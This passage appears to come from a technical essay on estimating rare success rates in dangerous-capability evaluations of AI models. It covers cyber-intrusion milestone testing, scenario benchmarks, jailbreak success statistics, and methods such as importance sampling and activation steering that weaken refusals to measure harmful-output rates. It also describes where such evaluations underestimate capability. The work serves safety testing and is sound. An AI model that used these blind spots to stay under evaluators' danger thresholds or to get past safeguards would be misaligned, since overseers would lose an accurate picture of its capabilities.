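With s = 0.999 and k = 3, the error rate per move falls to about one in a billion, so the risk of an error anywhere in the puzzle is only 0.1%. In the ten-step task, the same voting rule would raise the success rate of a model with a step rate of 0.8 from 11% to 86%. It would not help at a step rate of 0.5, because the wrong answer would win the vote as often as the right one. Retrying helps at 0.5 because the model gets feedback from the world. Voting works without feedback, but only if the right answer is the most common one.

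The Towers of Hanoi is a much easier case than a network intrusion. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the plan, and their moves were all nearly alike, whereas an attacker has to discover the plan and can't always undo a bad action. Still, GPT-4.1 mini was not a leading model, and its uncorrected step rate implied certain failure. It succeeded because of the scaffold around it, so a product of first-attempt step rates isn't an upper limit on what a model could do in a better scaffold.

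### One hard step

Even in this puzzle, where the moves were very uniform, one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail. The steps of an attack vary much more, and the ten-step example changes considerably when its steps differ.

Suppose a model attempts two ten-step tasks. On the even task, it completes each step with probability 0.626. On the bottleneck task, it completes each of the first nine steps with probability 0.99 and the last step with probability 0.01.

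| | Even task | Bottleneck task |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Average steps completed | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| End-to-end rate with one retry per step | 22% | 2% |
| End-to-end rate if the last step becomes certain | 1.5% | 91% |

The end-to-end rates are the same, but the average number of completed steps differs fivefold. That average also depends on the order of the steps. If the hard step came first on the bottleneck task, the model would complete an average of 0.1 steps instead of 8.6, but its chance of finishing would be the same.

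The average number of steps completed also misleads about how close each model is to a much higher success rate. A tester would worry less about a model that averaged 1.7 of ten steps on the even task than about one that averaged 8.6 on the bottleneck task. Yet general improvements in persistence, such as retries, raise the success rate on the even task to 22% and barely help on the bottleneck task. If the model instead learns to do the last step reliably, it goes from almost never completing the bottleneck task to almost always completing it, while perfecting any one step of the even task raises the success rate there only to 1.5%.

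If runs complete m of n steps on average, the end-to-end success rate can't exceed m/n, because every successful run contributes all n steps. It also can't be lower than m − (n − 1), because a failed run contributes at most n − 1. On a ten-step task, that lower limit is above zero only when the average exceeds nine. AISI reported an average of 22 out of 32 steps for Mythos Preview, which is compatible with any end-to-end rate from 0% to 69%.

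Testers lose most of the useful information when they take the average. The share of runs that pass each checkpoint would distinguish the two tasks. In 100 runs of the even task, about 63 would complete the first step, 39 the second and 25 the third. On the bottleneck task, 91 would complete the first nine steps, but only one would complete the tenth. Dividing each count by the one before it gives the success rate for each step, and a sudden drop shows where the obstacle is.

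### Step rates that change along the way

Step rates can also fall as a run goes on. Sinha and colleagues tested this on a task so simple that only slips in execution could cause failure. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each of a set of common words. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best of the main group, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant step rate of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns.

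Part of the cause was the models' own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further the more errors they planted. Larger models were just as susceptible, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Most current agents reason this way, so the effect is probably weaker in them. Where it remains, a tester who measures each step without earlier errors in the record would miss it.

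Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, looked for the same kind of decline in more realistic work. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, 23,392 runs in all. The tasks would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to more than two hours. Average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest.

They conclude that success falls faster than independent steps would predict. In one of their examples, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task is equivalent to four short ones, the model should succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long tasks, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The evidence for a general rule is weaker than this example suggests. By the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than predicted. On medium tasks, treated as two short ones, six of the ten did worse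 than predicted.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster decline to correlated errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. But for a given average step success rate, correlation alone raises the end-to-end success rate. Suppose a model completes each step with probability 0.9 in half of its runs and 0.1 in the other half. Its average step rate is 0.5, which would give a 0.1% chance of completing ten independent steps. Its actual end-to-end rate is 17%, because most of the failures fall in the bad runs and about 35% of the good runs complete all ten steps.

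A better explanation for the shortfalls is that longer tasks have harder steps. For one model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. Errors can't have accumulated before the first subtask, so that part of the decline must come from the tasks or from how the model approaches them. Human working time is also a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, while programming tasks that take a person just as long needed 15 to 25. Khanal and colleagues' partial-credit score, which weights subtasks by importance, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for programming between the shortest and longest tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing.

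So step success rates from short tasks don't transfer reliably to long ones. A tester can multiply step rates with any confidence only if they come from the steps of the long task itself.

### The milestone method

Whole runs supply few data about late steps. On the even task, only one or two runs in a hundred ever reach the tenth. The milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024 for tests of dangerous capabilities, gets round this by starting the model partway. For each milestone, the tester puts the model in the state it would be in after passing all the earlier ones, lets it run until it passes or fails, and records the share of passes. The estimated end-to-end rate is the product of these shares:

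$$\hat p=\hat s_1\times\hat s_2\times\cdots\times\hat s_n.$$

If a model can succeed only by passing every milestone in order, its chance of success equals the product of the conditional rates, even if the milestones aren't independent. The risk comes from the prepared starting states, as it did for the guarantee that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated.

The gain in precision can be large. Suppose the success rate is 0.5 on each of ten steps, so the true end-to-end rate is 0.1%, and the tester has the budget for 300 runs. With 30 runs at each milestone, the typical error of the estimate is about 0.6 times the true rate. With 300 whole runs, it is 1.8 times the true rate, and the tester has a 75% chance of seeing no successes. Milestone runs are also shorter. A whole run attempts two steps on average before failing, so the same budget covers about 600 milestone runs, which reduces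 the typical error to 0.4 times the true rate. The saving is larger if a failing agent keeps trying until its token budget runs out.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that splitting a task into milestones never makes the estimate less precise if each milestone gets as many runs as the whole task would. On a ten-step task, that means ten times as many runs. If the total stays at 300 runs, milestones are more precise only when the end-to-end success rate is below about 2%. At a step success rate of 0.95, the relative error is 0.13 with milestones and 0.05 with whole runs. This disadvantage disappears if the total is counted in steps attempted rather than runs. Either way, milestones help most when success is rare.

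Højmark and colleagues then checked whether the estimates were right. They built ten harmless tasks with two to eight milestones each, in which each part depended on the result of the part before. In one task, the agent followed a trail of puzzles through a series of folders, and in another it analysed a file of sales data. GPT-4o attempted most of the tasks and GPT-3.5 the rest. They ran each whole task 100 times and each milestone another 100 times. Runs at later milestones continued from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone, so the model itself had produced the starting states.

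They graded the whole runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct answer at every milestone, in order, and at the end. The milestone estimates then agreed well with the measured rates, and only one task's rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted, and seven of the ten tasks had rates outside the interval, all above it.

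| Task (number of milestones) | Measured rate, outcome only | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated doubling (8) | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Sales data (2) | 95% | 77% | 5.5% |
| Freon volume (2) | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Scavenger hunt (5) | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Debugging (2) | 40% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Script editing (2) | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

For four of the seven misses (sales data, freon volume, the scavenger hunt and script editing), the gap is too large to be chance. In two of the other misses, the measured rate exceeds the interval by less than two percentage points, which could be sampling error, since each rate comes from 100 runs.

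Script editing matters most here because it was the only task with a success rate below 20%, and low rates are the reason for using milestones. The milestone estimate was 0.1%, with an interval reaching up to 0.3%, but three of the 100 whole runs produced the right final answer, which is thirty times the estimated rate. The estimate also missed on this task under strict grading, but that miss rests on one success in 100 runs, which would happen about a quarter of the time at a true rate of 0.3%. The experiment supports the method's arithmetic at moderate and high success rates, but gives very little evidence about how it performs at the low rates that matter for onset.

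### Routes the milestones leave out

The underestimates arise because milestones describe one route to the goal, and a model may take another. It may do the parts in a different order, skip one, or guess an intermediate result. Højmark and colleagues give the example of debugging a large codebase, where a model could reasonably start with any of several bugs. The calculation treats a run that reaches the goal without passing the milestones as a failure.

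Suppose the success rate on each step of the ten-step task is 0.5, and 2% of runs find an unplanned shortcut to the goal. The true end-to-end rate is then about 2.1%, but the milestone method gives 0.1%. If the danger level is 1%, the method would put the model safely below onset when it is well past it. More runs per milestone would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Underestimating is the worse error for an alarm, and the problem is likely to grow as models get better at finding routes that the test's designers did not think of.

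Prepared starting states can push the estimate the other way. If a human expert wrote the solution up to the checkpoint, the model inherits a tidy record with no mistakes, and the errors that Sinha and colleagues planted show how much that can matter to some models. It may also inherit hints, because a state containing the right password implicitly tells the model that passwords were the way in. Starting from the model's own successful runs avoids both problems but creates another: when only a few runs pass an early milestone, every later run descends from those few, however untypical they are. (Multilevel splitting, a family of methods from the study of rare failures, handles such restarts more systematically.)

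So the true success rate on the whole task may be higher or lower than the product. Testers can reduce the bias by defining a milestone as a position gained, such as administrator rights on a server, instead of a particular way of gaining it. They should also run the whole task several times and grade only the outcome. If those runs succeed more often than the product predicts, other routes exist.

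### Expert best-of-N

If the model never passes some milestone, the product is zero and the method has the same difficulty as before. Phuong and colleagues proposed a fallback in which a human expert helps, and the tester converts the amount of help into a probability. Each time the agent has to act, the tester samples N possible outputs and sorts them by the probability the model gave them. The expert takes the first one on the list that would make progress. If that is number i, the tester multiplies the estimate by

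$$\frac{1}{i(i+1)},$$

which is 1/2 for the first output, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over an endless list these factors add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, and outputs further down the list count as more help.

The method is flawed because the factor never exceeds one half, however easy the step. If all N outputs would have worked, the expert contributed nothing and the factor should be 1. In a ten-step task with one action per step, even a perfect model would get an estimate of only (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. That is the true success rate of a model with a 50% chance of succeeding at each step. With three actions per step, the highest possible estimate would be about one in a billion.

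Højmark and colleagues tried this on their ten tasks, with 16 outputs per action and three expert-guided runs per task. The estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the measured rates. On repeated doubling, the model succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, which is what multiplying eight probabilities of one half would give. They also point out that no table converting estimates to true success rates could fix the method. Adding enough trivial actions to the end of an easy task lowers its estimate to that of a task the model almost never completes, without making the easy task harder.

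Expert guidance can still be informative as long as readers don't treat the result as a success rate. A guided run that reaches the goal shows that the model can produce every action on at least one successful route. The steps where the expert had to look far down the model's list of proposed actions show where the model is weakest.

### Testing the chain as well as the links

These methods all estimate success on the whole task from its parts. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* treats combining the parts as a separate skill. It describes three levels of test. A task needs a single skill, a path is a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack, and a campaign is a full attack with several possible routes and obstacles. To build a scenario, Irregular analyses a real incident, maps the attacker's choices and what each depended on, and creates a new private environment with the same structure.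 The model must keep track of what it has gained, choose among branches and recover from its own errors. Irregular admits that its measures of how errors build up are still coarse, and that no simulation fully reproduces a live network with people in it.

There is good evidence that models do better on separate tasks than on whole scenarios. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI model, the average success rate on separate tasks was 80% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, 79% for network attacks and 49% for evading detection, but the model completed no scenario. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of the next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, reports 72%, 86% and 53% on the same three kinds of task, and that model also completed no scenario. Irregular calls the difference a composition gap and attributes it to unreliable sequencing and adaptation, not to missing techniques.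 *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), a set of open cyber ranges, found similar weaknesses in the systems it tested, which missed hidden ways in, gave unstable results across repeated runs and failed at multistep chains after the first break-in.

However, multiplying the success rates of the individual steps could explain much of this gap. If a ten-step scenario had four vulnerability steps, four network steps and two evasion steps, and the models did as well on each as on Irregular's separate tasks, the end-to-end success rate would be 3.8% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 4.1% for GPT-5.3-Codex. At 3.8%, thirty runs would all fail about 31% of the time, so zero successes would not be surprising even if the models had no special difficulty chaining steps together.

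A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fits this pattern. It averaged 91%, 98% and 56% on the three kinds of task, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At those rates, it would complete the imaginary scenario 20% of the time. It succeeded in 28% of its attempts at real scenarios and completed 7 of the 11 at least once. The two figures are close partly by luck, since the mix of steps is invented and the separate tasks may have changed between evaluations. But a moderate rise in the step rates is enough to raise a scenario score from nothing to a substantial level, without any sudden gain in planning ability.

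Partial progress doesn't show why a model fails to finish a task either. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an open model often completed reconnaissance or an early break-in but never a whole scenario, and attributes this to weakness in sustained execution. But most runs would also end early if each step had an independent chance of failure. To tell these explanations apart, testers could start the model at a late stage of a scenario and compare its success there with its success after reaching the same stage unaided. If it does well from the prepared state and badly from its own, it has trouble sustaining a long operation. If it does equally badly from both, the stage itself is hard.

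Scenario tests have a practical advantage when separate tasks become too easy to distinguish strong models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard separate tasks at least once, and their averages were nearly the same. Small differences in strong models' success rates on each step are hard to measure on separate tasks but have large effects on a chain of steps. In the ten-step example, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the end-to-end rate from 60% to 90%.

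Irregular also has a scoring system for how hard a scenario is. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* rates each step from 0 to about 10 by how difficult it would be for a human specialist, then combines the n step scores c₁ to cₙ with one score for planning and orchestration:

$$\text{scenario score}=\frac{\text{orchestration}}{5}+\ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{c_i}-(n-1)\right).$$

The exponentials give the hardest step the most weight, and the scenario score is never below that step's score. Irregular's current best estimate is that orchestration adds at most two points. In its worked example, a ten-step operation modelled on a Russian espionage group, the hardest step scores 3.4, which is within the range for a newcomer to security research. The whole operation scores 5.4, which calls for an experienced researcher.

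A single SOLVE+ total can hide a bottleneck, just as an end-to-end rate can. Ignoring orchestration, ten steps of difficulty 3 give a total of 5.3, and nine steps of difficulty 1 plus one of difficulty 5 give 5.1. Irregular therefore publishes the step scores beside the total. The test's designers assign these scores before any model attempts the test, and the scores measure difficulty for people. They help a tester choose scenarios of graded difficulty, but they can't be converted into a model's success rate.

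### What to report

| Purpose | What to report |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a model has reached the danger level | Successes and number of whole runs, graded on outcome, with an upper bound |
| Estimating a rate too low for whole runs to show | The milestone product, with its error and any routes it leaves out |
| Comparing models that all score zero | The share of runs that pass each checkpoint |
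| Finding what holds a model back | The success rate at each milestone, from prepared states and from the model's own |
| Judging how far one improvement could take it | The milestone product, recalculated with retries and with the weakest step made certain |

Successes on whole runs should override all other evidence, because they need no assumption about how the steps combine. If the product of the milestone success rates is above the danger level, that is a reason to raise the alarm, or at least to do more whole runs. A product below that level is much weaker evidence of safety, because it may leave out routes to success that the evaluators didn't plan for.

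Once a tester has the milestone rates, the last calculation in the table takes almost no extra work, and it gives a warning that the end-to-end rate and the average number of completed steps cannot. It shows that retries would raise the model's success rate from 0.9% to 22% on the even task, and that one new skill would raise it to 91% on the bottleneck task. A developer who knows which case applies can watch for the specific improvement that would bring the model past the danger level.

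## Can a tiny success rate be estimated without seeing a success?

After 300 runs without a success, a tester can be fairly sure that a model's success rate is below 1%, but can't tell whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million. At $50 a run, a success costs an attacker about $50,000 on average at the higher rate and $50 million at the lower. Measuring a rate p to within about 10% by repetition alone takes around 100/p runs. For a rate of one in a million, that is 100 million runs, which would cost about $5 billion.

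Statisticians have two ways to estimate a success rate too small to observe directly. They can extrapolate from many easily obtained samples to a number of attempts too large to run, or they can sample from a distorted distribution in which success is common and then correct for the distortion. Researchers have recently applied both methods to language models, but mostly to short pieces of text, and a network intrusion is a much harder case.

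### Why some tasks stay unsolved after many attempts

A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row and a 0.003% chance of failing a hundred times. If the model instead attempts a large set of tasks with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 20%, its average success rate is still 10%, but 42% of the tasks remain unsolved after ten attempts at each, 5% after a hundred, and 0.5% after a thousand. The model tends to solve the easier tasks first, so the average success rate on the remaining tasks keeps falling.

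In this example, ten times as many attempts eventually leave a tenth as many tasks unsolved. This is a power law,

$$1-\text{pass@}k\approx a\,k^{-b},$$

with b = 1, where pass@k is now an average over all the tasks. If b were 0.3, ten times as many attempts would only halve the number of unsolved tasks. Brown and colleagues (2024) found power laws of this kind for mathematics problems, and Hughes and colleagues (2024) found them for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out where they come from. They proved that, for large k and under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. The more tasks have tiny success rates, the smaller b is.

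In recorded attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts, the failure probability on each problem or prompt fell exponentially with the number of attempts, even where the average across them followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception, as its average failure rate fell faster than any power law. This happened because every harmful prompt had worked on it at least once within the attempts available, so there was no tail of very resistant prompts to slow the average's decline.

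The unsolved share of tasks can't keep falling as a power law if some of the tasks are impossible. If the true success rate is zero on 5% of the tasks, the unsolved share levels off at 5%. After a hundred attempts per task, a tester can't distinguish those tasks from ones with a success rate of one in 10,000, and extrapolating the power law means assuming that every task has a nonzero success rate.

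### Forecasting many attempts from a few

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found several faults in the obvious way to forecast pass@k, which is to plot it for small k on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. All the points on the curve come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much more precise than others. The slope at small k may also reflect a component that fades as k grows. On their data, the fitted lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

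Their own method models the spread of success rates instead. It assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution, finds the parameters α and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and averages over that distribution:

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right].$$

The method also gives more attempts to the hardest problems, because they determine pass@k when k is large. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on coding problems, mathematics problems and harmful prompts, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each. Using an average of 1 to 100 attempts per problem, they predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000, and their forecasts were closer to the measured values than those of the earlier methods.

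The fitted distribution also gives a forecast for a task that the model has never solved. If the fit gives α = 0.3 and β = 1, a task that the model has failed on all 100 attempts has a 51% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000. With α = 0.05, the chance is 11%. Both forecasts use the same 100 failures, so the difference comes entirely from how the model did on other tasks. The forecast is therefore reasonable for one more coding problem from the same collection, but much less so for a full network intrusion included in a suite of short hacking exercises.

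If the model fails every attempt at every task, the method forecasts failure for any k, as does Tironi and colleagues' method. Kazdan and colleagues also assume that each attempt starts afresh, so an attacker who uses what they learned from one run in the next could do better than the forecast. Kazdan and colleagues made 10,000 attempts per problem, so they couldn't check success rates below about one in 10,000.

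### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn from prompts that never produce the behaviour in testing. For example, if none of 1,000 prompts gets a model to reveal dangerous information, the method forecasts in four steps whether any of 100,000 similar prompts would.

1. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability p, which is the probability that one output from that prompt shows the behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, they can calculate p by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to its successive tokens. This works even if p is one in a trillion and the sentence never appears in a sample.
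2. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. They look at the fraction S(ψ) of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that ln S(ψ) should be close to a straight line, cψ + d, among the highest scores. They fit c and d to the ten highest scores.
4. The best of n prompts should score near the point where S = 1/n, which is ψₙ = −(ln n + d)/c. They convert this back to a probability, exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

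For example, suppose that one tested prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the scores follow a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast for the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 prompts is then 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, which is about 170 times the 10⁻⁴ level seen in testing.

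Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 generated prompts per substance and four Anthropic models. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. For an alarm, underestimates are worse than overestimates. The forecasts of the worst prompt's elicitation probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts instead of only the top ten.

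However, some forecasts were far off. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average.

Most of these tests used one fixed sentence per substance. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs from each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts remained good, and were correct in 75% of cases about whether the best prompt would work more than half the time. But this took at least a million outputs, and it again needed some successes, since a prompt with none has a score of minus infinity.

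To apply the method to hacking, a tester could treat each variation of the instructions or tools as a prompt and its success rate as the elicitation probability. At least ten variations would then have to succeed sometimes. The tester couldn't calculate the success rate from token probabilities instead, because a successful intrusion has no fixed transcript. The rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the transcripts that would work, and nobody can list them. A single transcript's probability is tiny even if the model gives each token a high probability. For 100,000 tokens at 0.9 each, it is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁶. The forecast also assumes that attackers draw prompts from the same source as the testers, but real attackers adapt theirs to what the model does.

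### Making success common and correcting for it

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation. Suppose a model succeeds only if it makes two unusual choices in a row, each with probability 1%. Its success rate is one in 10,000, so 100 runs will almost certainly all fail. If a tester alters the model to make each choice half the time, about 25 of 100 runs succeed. Each success was (0.5/0.01)² = 2,500 times as likely as in the original model, so the tester counts it as 1/2,500 of a success. The estimate is (25/2,500)/100, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's success rate. Its typical error is 17%, and sampling from the original model would take about 333,000 runs to match that.

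In general, if P(y) is the probability of output y under the original model and Q(y) its probability under the altered one, the estimate from N samples of the altered model is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[y_i\text{ succeeds}].$$

The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every successful output that the original can, but it can still be badly wrong nearly every time. Suppose the model in the example has a second route to success, which the original takes with probability 0.0009 and the altered model with probability 0.00001. The true success rate is then one in 1,000. In 99.9% of batches of 100 runs, the second route never appears and the estimate stays near one in 10,000, which is ten times too low. In the other 0.1%, a single success by the second route counts as 90 successes and the estimate jumps to 90%.

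Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, introduced this problem for language models as "low probability estimation". They fed random strings to very small models, with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured on 4.3 billion random inputs. They then compared estimation methods, each limited to 65,536 calls to the model. Their two importance sampling methods, which shifted the inputs towards strings that favoured the target token, were the most accurate.

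Wu and Hilton also tested methods that don't need to observe any successes. A network computes its next token from a list of internal numbers called activations. One method splits each sampled list into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 samples into about four billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the target token. This was less accurate than importance sampling, but it doesn't require finding an input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton use the cryptographic function SHA-256 as an example of where that would be essential. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

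Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, moved from single tokens to whole answers. They first showed that a few samples can miss harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. To estimate such rates with fewer samples, they steered the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, which made harmful answers more likely. They could also blend the steered model with the original, or use the steered model for only the first few tokens and the original for the rest. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

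Their check provides weaker evidence at rates that low than at rates of one in 1,000 and above, because they compared the estimates with the results of 10,000 plain samples. An event with a probability of one in 10,000 fails to appear in that many samples 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate applies only to the wording tested.

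### Approaching success in stages

Multilevel splitting replaces one very unlikely event with a series of fairly likely ones. It needs a score that rises as a sample gets closer to success. A tester draws 1,000 samples, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and copies them until there are 1,000 again. The lowest score kept becomes the cut-off. The tester then changes each copy at random, rejecting changes that take its score below the cut-off, and repeats the process with a higher cut-off each round. If a tenth of the samples in the fifth round succeed, the estimated probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, from 5,000 samples. The milestone method also multiplies conditional success rates, but multilevel splitting sets its cut-offs from the data and can use as many as the score allows.

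*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's single-token problem. Text is hard to change in small steps, so the method changed activations instead and scored them by the margin between the target token and its strongest alternative. On the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods often found no input that triggered the target token and returned an estimate of zero. Splitting usually avoided this, but it relied on a fitted distribution of activations, and its estimates were sometimes much too low where the fit was poor.

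They also changed how to grade the estimates. Wu and Hilton's measure of error gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate that is ten times too low and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. It becomes infinite when the estimate is zero. For a true rate p and an estimate p̂, Parulekar and Liu use

$$L=\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at zero, and α sets the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets almost the same penalty as one ten times too high. Above 1.5, underestimates get the larger penalty, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives Wu and Hilton's measure. The penalty is always lowest at the true rate, so deliberate exaggeration is not rewarded.

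The best method depended on α. At α = 1.5, splitting did best on two of the three models and tied on the third with Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activations. At α = 2, recombining did best because its errors were mostly overestimates. A tester who worries more about a late alarm than a false one might therefore prefer it. But the overestimates are a poor safety margin, because they were largest for the rarest tokens and a tester facing a new event wouldn't know their size.

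Splitting needs a good score, and most language model failures have no obvious one. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn the score from examples by measuring how close a sample's internal representation is to those of known failures. They calculate that, for an event with a probability of one in 100,000, splitting needs about 100,000 samples to match plain sampling with 10 million. On altered images of handwritten digits, their average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of an older splitting method with a hand-made score, though the average failure rate there was 0.4%, which is not very rare.

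They then estimated how often a chatbot's users would get past its safeguards if a small fraction of them were attackers. Their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The event was rare mainly because Wang and colleagues multiplied the attacks' success rate of 5–25% by the assumed fraction of attackers, which was as low as one in 1,000. The error rose to about 42% when they switched to another style of attack without recalibrating on labelled examples, and a tester whose model has never succeeded has no labelled successes to calibrate with.

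Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the true rate is at least a twentieth of their method's estimate with 95% confidence. This guarantee limits only overestimation, so it can support raising an alarm but can't show that a rate is safely low.

### Rates as low as one in a billion

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports the most ambitious results. They retrain a copy of the model to make the rare event common, sample from the copy, and reweight the samples to correct for the retraining. Because almost no early samples succeed, they train on a substitute signal that is available in every sample. For example, if the event is the appearance of a certain word, the signal is that word's log-probability averaged over all positions in the output. A penalty for departing from the original model keeps the copy from learning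 only one easy way to produce the event. They adjust the strength of the penalty during training according to how uneven the weights become.

The tests covered over 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Most of the events were a chosen token appearing in an output of up to 50 tokens. For events of this kind with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, which is crude but easily accurate enough to tell one in a thousand from one in a million.

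Yang and colleagues could check these results because they studied single-token events. The model assigns a probability to the target token at every position, even when it picks another, so adding up these probabilities over ordinary outputs gives an accurate reference value. This method doesn't work for an event such as "the agent gained control of the network". Yang and colleagues also warn that the weights can look fine when the samples miss whole routes to the event, as in the example with the second route, because the samples contain no information about routes that never appear in them.

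### From short texts to long agent runs

| Source | Event | Rarest rate tested | Successes needed to set up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | A chosen next token, over random inputs | 10⁻⁹ | No |
| Parulekar and Liu | A chosen next token, over random inputs | 10⁻⁹ | No |
| Angell and colleagues | A harmful or otherwise undesirable answer | About 10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | A jailbreak among mostly harmless users | About 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Yes |
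| Yang and colleagues | Mostly a chosen token in a short output | 10⁻⁹ | No, but a substitute signal |

None of these experiments involved an agent completing a task in an environment. Many of the harmful answers were also rare for a different reason than hacking successes are. A model trained to refuse often has the relevant knowledge, so steering only has to weaken the refusal. If a model fails at an intrusion because it can't find an unusual flaw, steering may have nothing comparable to weaken.

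Importance weights can be calculated without differentiating through the simulated network. The network responds to a given command in the same way whichever model sent it, so the probability of its response cancels out of P/Q, leaving only the probabilities of the model's own tokens. A tester can't differentiate through the network to calculate how a slight change in a command would alter the final outcome, which rules out training the model directly on the outcome by following such gradients. Yang and colleagues' training procedure doesn't need these gradients either, because it differentiates only through the model's token probabilities.

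Long outputs are a much greater difficulty. The weight of a run is the product of one ratio for every token, so small random differences accumulate. If the ratios vary independently by about 10% from token to token among successful runs, 100 successful outputs of 50 tokens are about as informative as 61 with equal weights. For outputs of 1,000 tokens, it takes about 22,000 successes to be as informative as a single success would be if the weights were equal. AISI's runs on The Last Ones had a budget of 100 million tokens. Switching back to the original model partway through, as Angell and colleagues do, helps because every token after the switch has a ratio of 1. But in a long run, the tester has to know which few tokens are decisive.

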